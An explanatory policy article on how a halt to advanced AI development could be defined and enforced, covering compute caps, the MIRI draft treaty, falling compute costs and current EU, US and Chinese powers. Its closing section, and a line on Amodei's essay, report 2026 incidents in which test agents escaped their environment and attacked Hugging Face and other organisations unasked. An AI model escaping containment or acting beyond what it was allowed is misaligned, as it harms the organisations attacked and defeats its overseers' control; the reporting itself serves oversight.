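# Enforcing a halt to advanced AI development across rival nations

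## What a halt would stop and who would have to obey it

A moratorium on advanced AI development is a binding stop on specified kinds of AI work, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Laboratories would have to obey it even if they disagreed with it, and governments would need a way to tell whether they were complying. As of November 2026, no such halt is in force. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents but not to limit development. Many researchers and campaigners and some company heads want governments to be able to do more. They mainly fear that AI systems will become too capable for people to control, perhaps quickly, once AI does most of the work of building its own successors.

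Several other proposals resemble a moratorium but differ from it in ways that matter for enforcement. Pacing means limiting the speed of some AI development without stopping it. A compute cap forbids training a model with more than a set amount of computation, but developers can still train models below the cap and find ways to get more out of the same amount. A ban on superintelligence forbids an outcome, AI that far exceeds human ability. Nobody can say in advance which project would produce it, so the ban needs another rule to define where developers must stop. A pause by one company binds only that company, for as long as it chooses. These proposals can also be combined, and the most detailed draft treaty so far bans superintelligence through a moratorium and uses a compute cap to define where the moratorium begins.

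### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the automated process that repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's performance. The draft treaty just mentioned, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes the long first phase on huge datasets (pre-training) and all later refinement (post-training). Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

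A halt would normally stop training but allow inference on existing models, so that businesses and the public could keep using the tools they have. This only works if the halt comes before anyone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running. After that, as Scher and colleagues point out, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require much more intrusive measures.

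Training and inference both use compute, or computing power. Computation is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips vary so much, proposals often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

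Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 running at peak speed would need about 128 years to do that much arithmetic, and a thousand of them would need 47 days. At half of peak speed, the rate assumed in the draft's cost estimates, a thousand would need roughly three months.

### Why proposals start from chips

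Most of the case for enforcing a halt through chips is that a developer needs thousands of specialised ones working together to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). These chips are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), fill buildings and draw a lot of power, and an inspector who gets inside can count them. Code and research ideas matter as much to the result, but they fit on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do rather than the computation that goes into it, but a developer can estimate the FLOP before training, while nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities.

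The supply of chips also depends on a few firms. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty, describes the supply chain in a post about countries that might refuse to join. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them in only a couple of plants. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the smallest transistors. Three Korean and American companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that the chips require. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country's stock would dwindle without new supplies.

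The team wants this treaty, so it has some reason to emphasize how tight the bottlenecks are. It says that China is trying to replicate each step and making slow progress. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, is less sure that the bottlenecks will last. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, he finds that Chinese companies are building alternatives and tuning their models to the hardware they can get at home.

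The more serious weakness is that a given ability requires less and less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that needs a thousand chips today would need about 37 in three years, and inspectors would have to find equipment the size of a cupboard. Sudden jumps are worse because they come without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. They conclude that a halt on large training runs would not last unless governments also restricted some research into algorithms. Those restrictions would be far less popular, as they acknowledge, and far harder to check.

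### Who would have to obey

A halt would have to apply to an activity, such as training above a certain size, and bind whoever does it, because a fixed list of companies would go out of date fast. The frontier laboratories on such a list would now include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States. On the Chinese side, the Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. But rankings change quickly, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July 2026 to ninth by the middle of September. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies against dozens of Chinese ones that take turns near the top.

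How much a halt would achieve without China depends on how far behind the Chinese laboratories are, and the lag seems to be around half a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an estimate of six to seven months from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and suggests that the lag could reach nine. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, usually by months. Bloomberg Intelligence puts the gap at only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, but Mint reports that this figure compares scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's latest model got 81.1 and Anthropic's got 83.4. When the best models all score in the eighties, a difference of a couple of points may well represent several months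 of work.

On that basis, an American halt alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and the more recent figures give no reason to revise that. They estimated that if both countries halted but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would "likely" take a couple of years to catch up.

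This is why a halt would have to bind many parties besides the laboratories. Cloud providers rent out chips over the internet, so a company can train a model in a country where it has no staff and owns no machines. Data centres elsewhere in Asia already rent computing power to Chinese firms, according to Ahmed. The states that host such data centres would have to let someone check what the customers are doing. Chip makers would have to account for what they produce and where it goes, so the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have to take part, even though none of them is a leading developer of AI models.

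Taiwan raises a special difficulty because China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspection of its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues think a similar arrangement could cover its chip plants.

If the halt extends to research, it would bind individuals as well. The draft's guess is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. That is few enough for governments to track, but it also means a handful who moved to a country outside the agreement could make a real difference there.

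### What people have actually asked for

People often cite four documents together as calls to stop or slow AI. They ask for quite different things.

The earliest is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would oversee. The letter stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

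On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute also launched a broader and vaguer proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It sets no date and does not say who would judge whether either condition holds. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Some signatories resist the word "ban". Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, says in the same announcement that the statement is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety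 measures first.

The third document, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. Their only request was that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and the signatories disagree about whether anyone should use the tools once they exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One Google employee who signed considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. OpenAI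 responded that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the fourth. In June 2026, he asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for a government power to block the release of dangerous ones. By September he also wanted slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and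 on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, but that an extra year or two would be very valuable now. He would let the democracies slow down no more than their lead allows. In a passage Qian quotes, he warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than that. He therefore also backs tighter restrictions on chip sales to China and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

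Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without people setting the pace. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a promise that binds nobody else. A moratorium would hit his own business hard, but his claim that a halt is infeasible still deserves an answer, and it is largely a claim about enforcement.

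### The fullest draft

The most developed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work for MIRI, a nonprofit whose leading figures argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and the draft is correspondingly strict. The first of its four components is governance. The treaty would be open to all states and led by the United States and China. Those two would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. The council would oversee a technical body that could monitor training and propose changes to the rules. The second component is control of chips, which includes limiting the size of training runs, searching for existing chips, tracking new ones, and checking what they compute. The third restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence or make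 the treaty impossible to verify. The fourth covers nonproliferation and enforcement, starting with export controls and sanctions and extending to disrupting a forbidden project. The halt would continue until researchers had a record of solving the problem of control, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist and that the United States would be giving up its technological lead.

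Any halt, whether this one or a milder one, needs a rule precise enough for an engineer planning a training run to know whether the run is allowed. The parties must also decide who looks for breaches, since different people would trust a laboratory's own government, a rival government or a joint body to do it. They need to know what inspectors can see. Counting the chips in a declared building is a different task from finding an undeclared one, and neither reveals what the chips are computing. The parties also need to know what follows a breach, because inspection can expose a secret project but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, does nothing to prevent a government from breaking the rules openly.

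## Deciding what counts as a violation

A law against "dangerous AI" would leave each laboratory to decide whether its own work was dangerous. A compute cap instead sets a number that inspectors can compare with the chips on site. In their draft, Scher and colleagues treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's motive.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

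The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but they don't have to report smaller runs. Post-training has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, which also covers any further training of a model that predates the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take those weights back, but the post-training cap would limit how much people could legally improve the models.

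To get approval, a developer gives the treaty's technical body supervised access to the training code and data, and an estimate of the training FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors then check on site that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and either side can refuse approval. During training, the body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

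A FLOP total can't be observed from outside, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. Two servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it.

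Sixteen H100s, the most an unmonitored cluster can have, have a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP a second. At 50% utilisation, they would take about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run needs approval, and about four years to reach 10^24, above which it is forbidden. Scher and colleagues give half those times (7.3 days and two years) because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, and their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full one. On either estimate, the owner of such a cluster could secretly do a run that needs approval but would struggle to do a forbidden one. The 10^23 cap on retraining old models looks weaker, since the same chips would pass it in about five months.

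### Where other proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four set a cap. The four are the MIRI draft, the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023).

| Proposal | Forbids training above (FLOP) | Requires approval, a licence or a report above (FLOP) | Limits on speed (FLOP per second) |
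|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^19, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^20, report above 10^18 |

Nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, so the thousandfold spread in proposed caps probably reflects how much risk each group would accept. Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the computation used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 operations, to leave a margin for better algorithms. A cap of 10^27 would allow training runs more than 300 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

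A cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police than one of 10^24. At half of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need nearly eight months to reach 10^27, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in about 23 days. But the higher cap also permits much more capable models, and it would fail if one of them proved dangerous.

### How quickly a cap loses its force

Suppose better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given ability by r each year. After t years, matching a forbidden model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^24 / r^t FLOP. That falls to the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP when t = ln 100 / ln r, which is about 4.2 years if r is 3 and 2.6 years if r is 6. From then on, a developer could train an equally capable model without reporting it.

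The unmonitored cluster becomes a problem sooner. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s would need, two years from now, to match a model that would take them four years to train today.

| Yearly cut in compute needed | Years until today's 10^24 run needs only 10^22 | Time on 16 H100s, two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 1 year |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 6 weeks |
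| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2 weeks |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 10 hours |

*Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, about the amount used to train ChatGPT at the time. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since, a developer can now do with 10^24 FLOP what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

The table's threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold cut each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a cut of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Across that interval alone, the forbidden run would fall below the monitoring threshold in two and a half to eight years. The same paper cites a separate estimate of 3.2-fold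 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, based on the prices of running open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware.

Other estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6-fold for modern models. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, puts the published range at 3- to 60-fold in *The Closing Window* (2026). The widest spread is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found yearly cuts of 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but called the method "quite unreliable". A range of 2- to 6-fold seems the safest reading, with a real chance that recent progress has been faster.

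All of these rates come from a period when developers kept making training runs larger, and they may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the improvement appears only at large scale. The estimated gain over ten years is 22,000-fold, but models trained with about 10^16 FLOP may have gained only 20-fold. The improvement also came in a few jumps. For training runs at the scale of 2023, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of it (measured logarithmically), and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest.

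If algorithms mainly help large runs, a cap on large runs would also waste some algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only once a developer has enough training compute to use it. With compute frozen, capability eventually stops rising, however good the algorithms get. The paper also suggests that researchers under a long cap might focus on improving small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The finding about tiny models may not carry over, since 10^16 FLOP is a millionth of even the monitored threshold. A cap would probably lose effectiveness more slowly than the headline rates imply, at least at first, but nobody has observed the field under one.

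Governments could respond by lowering the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can cut a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. The limits also have little room to fall. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after a year and to fewer than two after two years, when it would cover private workstations. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more people could breach a lower threshold, and they expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before any other part of enforcement does.

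### Cases that test the rule

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt many tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The MIRI draft includes it in its definition of training, so it counts towards the 10^23 cap on old models. But the cap applies to a single run, and the draft leaves open whether ten successive runs on the same model count as one. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^22, releases the result and starts again could argue that each run complies. Applying the cap to a model's total training could fix this, but somebody would have to keep a record of that training for models downloaded from the internet.

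Inference creates a bigger gap. A company could run thousands of copies of an existing model to develop better algorithms without using any training FLOP. Scher and colleagues left this gap open because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much. That judgement now looks outdated. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, cites a test in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Anthropic ran the test itself and compared its models with only two people, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

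Barnett would have governments monitor inference once any model can substantially speed up AI research. He notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of compute, they may only be possible on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Aguirre's proposal goes further than the others on inference because it caps how fast a model runs. His limit of 10^20 FLOP a second is roughly what 100,000 H100s deliver at full speed, which still leaves room for a very large research effort.

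Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. If inspectors count only the compute used to train the small model, it can pick up much of what an older, larger model learned while staying under every threshold. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would count every computation that could have affected the result, such as the work of any AI that produced the training data, stopping only where a person has significantly changed the input. This rule closes the gap in principle, but a developer who trains on text from the internet can't tell how much of it an AI wrote or how much compute that took. The MIRI draft instead relies on inspectors reading the training data, which they see only for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

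Training spread over many sites is easy to classify as a violation but hard to detect. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s working on one job would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, assuming no losses from slow connections. The draft treats them as a single cluster because they work together, so the run is plainly illegal, but an inspector who visited any one site would find nothing wrong. Barnett suggests a tighter limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a smaller permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which he admits a competent adversary might evade. He also notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for this kind of training.

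The rule could stop harmless work on narrow scientific models, because a FLOP count does not distinguish a model that predicts how proteins fold from one that writes software. The draft lets the technical body exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP, if its head judges them safe and no council member objects. This is sensible, but it brings back the argument about what a model might do, which the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. A laboratory would also have a strong incentive to describe a general model as a medical one.

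### Why a cap on compute leads to limits on research

Several of these problems arise because people keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Barnett argues that governments would likely need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues worry about the falling cost of training, and also that an approach to AI other than today's neural networks might need so little compute that a cap would not restrict it.

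The draft covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training across scattered sites or in ways that avoid the thresholds, and into better AI chips and how to make them. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, host, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it does not advance general AI ability.

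To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom only some hundreds are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice any large secret effort, but concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

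Inspectors can also look for forbidden research by checking whether runs above 10^22 FLOP use methods that are not on the approved list. If one does, somebody has probably done work that the treaty restricts. This check seems more promising than the interviews because it depends on what the code does rather than on what researchers admit. It fails if the unapproved method is used only in smaller runs or in a country outside the agreement.

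The obvious objection to restricting research is that it limits scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in proposing them. But they argue that a halt would not last otherwise, and they point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

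Governments and scientists have accepted such limits before, but it is unclear whether these limits would survive in court. In 1979 the US government tried to stop The Progressive from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the secrecy law violates free speech. The government also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until it gave up in 1996. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of AI is already spread across private companies, whereas nuclear secrets began inside a government programme.

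Vagueness is a harder objection to answer. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, without attaching numbers to either phrase. Someone who finds a way to train a medical model with less compute may well have found one that works for any model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. The draft's remedy is a division that answers researchers' questions and redraws the boundary as the field changes, much as an American agency now does for nuclear secrets. This would help honest researchers who ask first, but it also gives officials a lot of discretion, and two rival governments would have to agree on how those officials use it.

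Critics also worry about surveillance. Researchers would face interviews by foreign officials, perhaps with their own government in the room, and penalties that the drafters say "may need to be severe". In a footnote, the drafters suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues reply that states already conduct extensive surveillance and inspect sensitive industries, and that narrow powers, transparency and joint control could limit abuse. Mainly, they argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. Readers who think that outcome is close will find this persuasive, but those who doubt it will see a certain harm being accepted for a speculative benefit.

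Interviews and employment records only work if people do the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the work themselves.

### Setting thresholds on activities instead

IFP proposes to regulate that automation directly. It considers the term "pacing" vague and suggests a conditional definition. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into other work, such as running existing models for more customers, building new applications, making automated research safer, or strengthening society's defences against what AI can do.

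This definition handles some cases that a compute cap misclassifies. Thousands of copies of an old model searching for better algorithms would count as a violation, however little training they involved, while a large protein model would not. The threshold would not become outdated as training became cheaper, because it doesn't depend on the cost of training. IFP also thinks that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future reach a compromise. Someone who expects automated research to stall would expect to lose nothing by agreeing to a limit they think nobody will reach.

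But IFP's proposal is much milder than a halt. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under this kind of pacing than it does today, and it wants any near-term policy to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It has not set the thresholds, and it leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of the research or on the abilities the research is meant to produce. There is little evidence for choosing a number. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its recent Mythos models started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

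The main difficulty would be measuring how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. An inspector can count chips, but this share shows up only in the laboratory's internal records, and the laboratory can describe the same work in several ways. For example, it could classify an agent's work on making training code run faster as either AI research or routine software engineering. A government could order its own companies to keep consistent records and let officials read them, but a rival government would have much less information.

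## Policing laboratories inside one country

A treaty binds states, but private companies do most frontier AI development. If the United States joined a halt, it would have to make OpenAI and Anthropic obey, and China would have to do the same with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Whether a government can enforce a halt on laboratories within its borders depends on its legal powers. Disclosure rules require a company to tell the public or a regulator what it is doing. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company's account is true. Licensing bars the company from starting until an official agrees. Inspection lets officials enter and look for themselves, even if the company has reported nothing. A power to stop lets them end a training run already under way. A halt would need licensing or a power to stop, plus some way for officials to learn what is happening inside the laboratory. As of December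 2026, AI laws in Europe, the United States and China provide for a lot of disclosure and some outside checking, but none of them expressly lets an official stop a training run.

### The powers governments have now

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of these. Companies must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. They must also report serious incidents and have outside experts test the model, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explains in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

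Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The office can first demand documents. If those leave doubts, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code, and then require the company to fix any problems it finds. A company that refuses documents or access can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. Fines for other violations can reach 3%, which for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion.

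The strongest measures apply to sales. *Article 93*, on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also ask for "mitigation measures" if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the whole Union. A lawyer might stretch that term to cover pausing a training run, but the Commission has not tried this, and a company would almost certainly challenge it in court.

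American law on frontier models comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that will register developers, charge them fees and write further rules, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the New York act is $1 million, a very small sum for a company that spends billions on data centres.

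Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, but they do not start until 1 January 2028. Each year an independent auditor will check whether a large developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor can see unredacted documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These protections are sensible, but an annual audit would usually come too late to catch a forbidden training run, which may take only weeks.

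Congress has passed no equivalent. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to read the reports. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists all the dates).

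China mainly regulates what the public can use. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Officials can inspect or suspend the service and ask about its training data. In practice this works like a licence to release a model. But the measures exempt anyone who develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model for its own use without registering it. The Chinese government has a lot of leverage over its technology firms and may well be able to stop one informally, but a foreign government would have little reason to rely on that.

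| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Outside checks | Licence | Official inspection | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | To the Commission | Expert testing of the most capable models | No | Yes, including source code | Can pull a model from the market |
| California | In force | To the public and the state | None required | No | None specified | No |
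| New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | To the public and the state | None required | Registration only | New office may write rules | No |
| Illinois | Enacted, audits from 2028 | To the public and the state | Yearly audit | No | None specified | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None required | Auditor promised by 31 December | No | No | No |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | To the regulator | Security assessment before public release | In effect, for public release | Yes, for public services | Can suspend a public service |

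The American state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that no federal attempt to override the states has been a statute. But federal pressure can weaken state laws without a statute, and Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

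The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence among the ideas with some bipartisan support.

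### What happened when AI agents escaped

Several incidents in 2026 show how these arrangements work under pressure. In July, OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when many of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part.

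Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had the best access to those agents, yet it took about a week to learn what they had done. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April.

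OpenAI also learned in August of access to systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks later. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But California counts losing control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and counts a model deceiving its own developer only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into a health insurer's computers could easily fall outside both categories, and then no deadline would apply.

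Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the European AI Office, but the Commission learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* recounts that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. On 6 November, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which of them took place in Europe.

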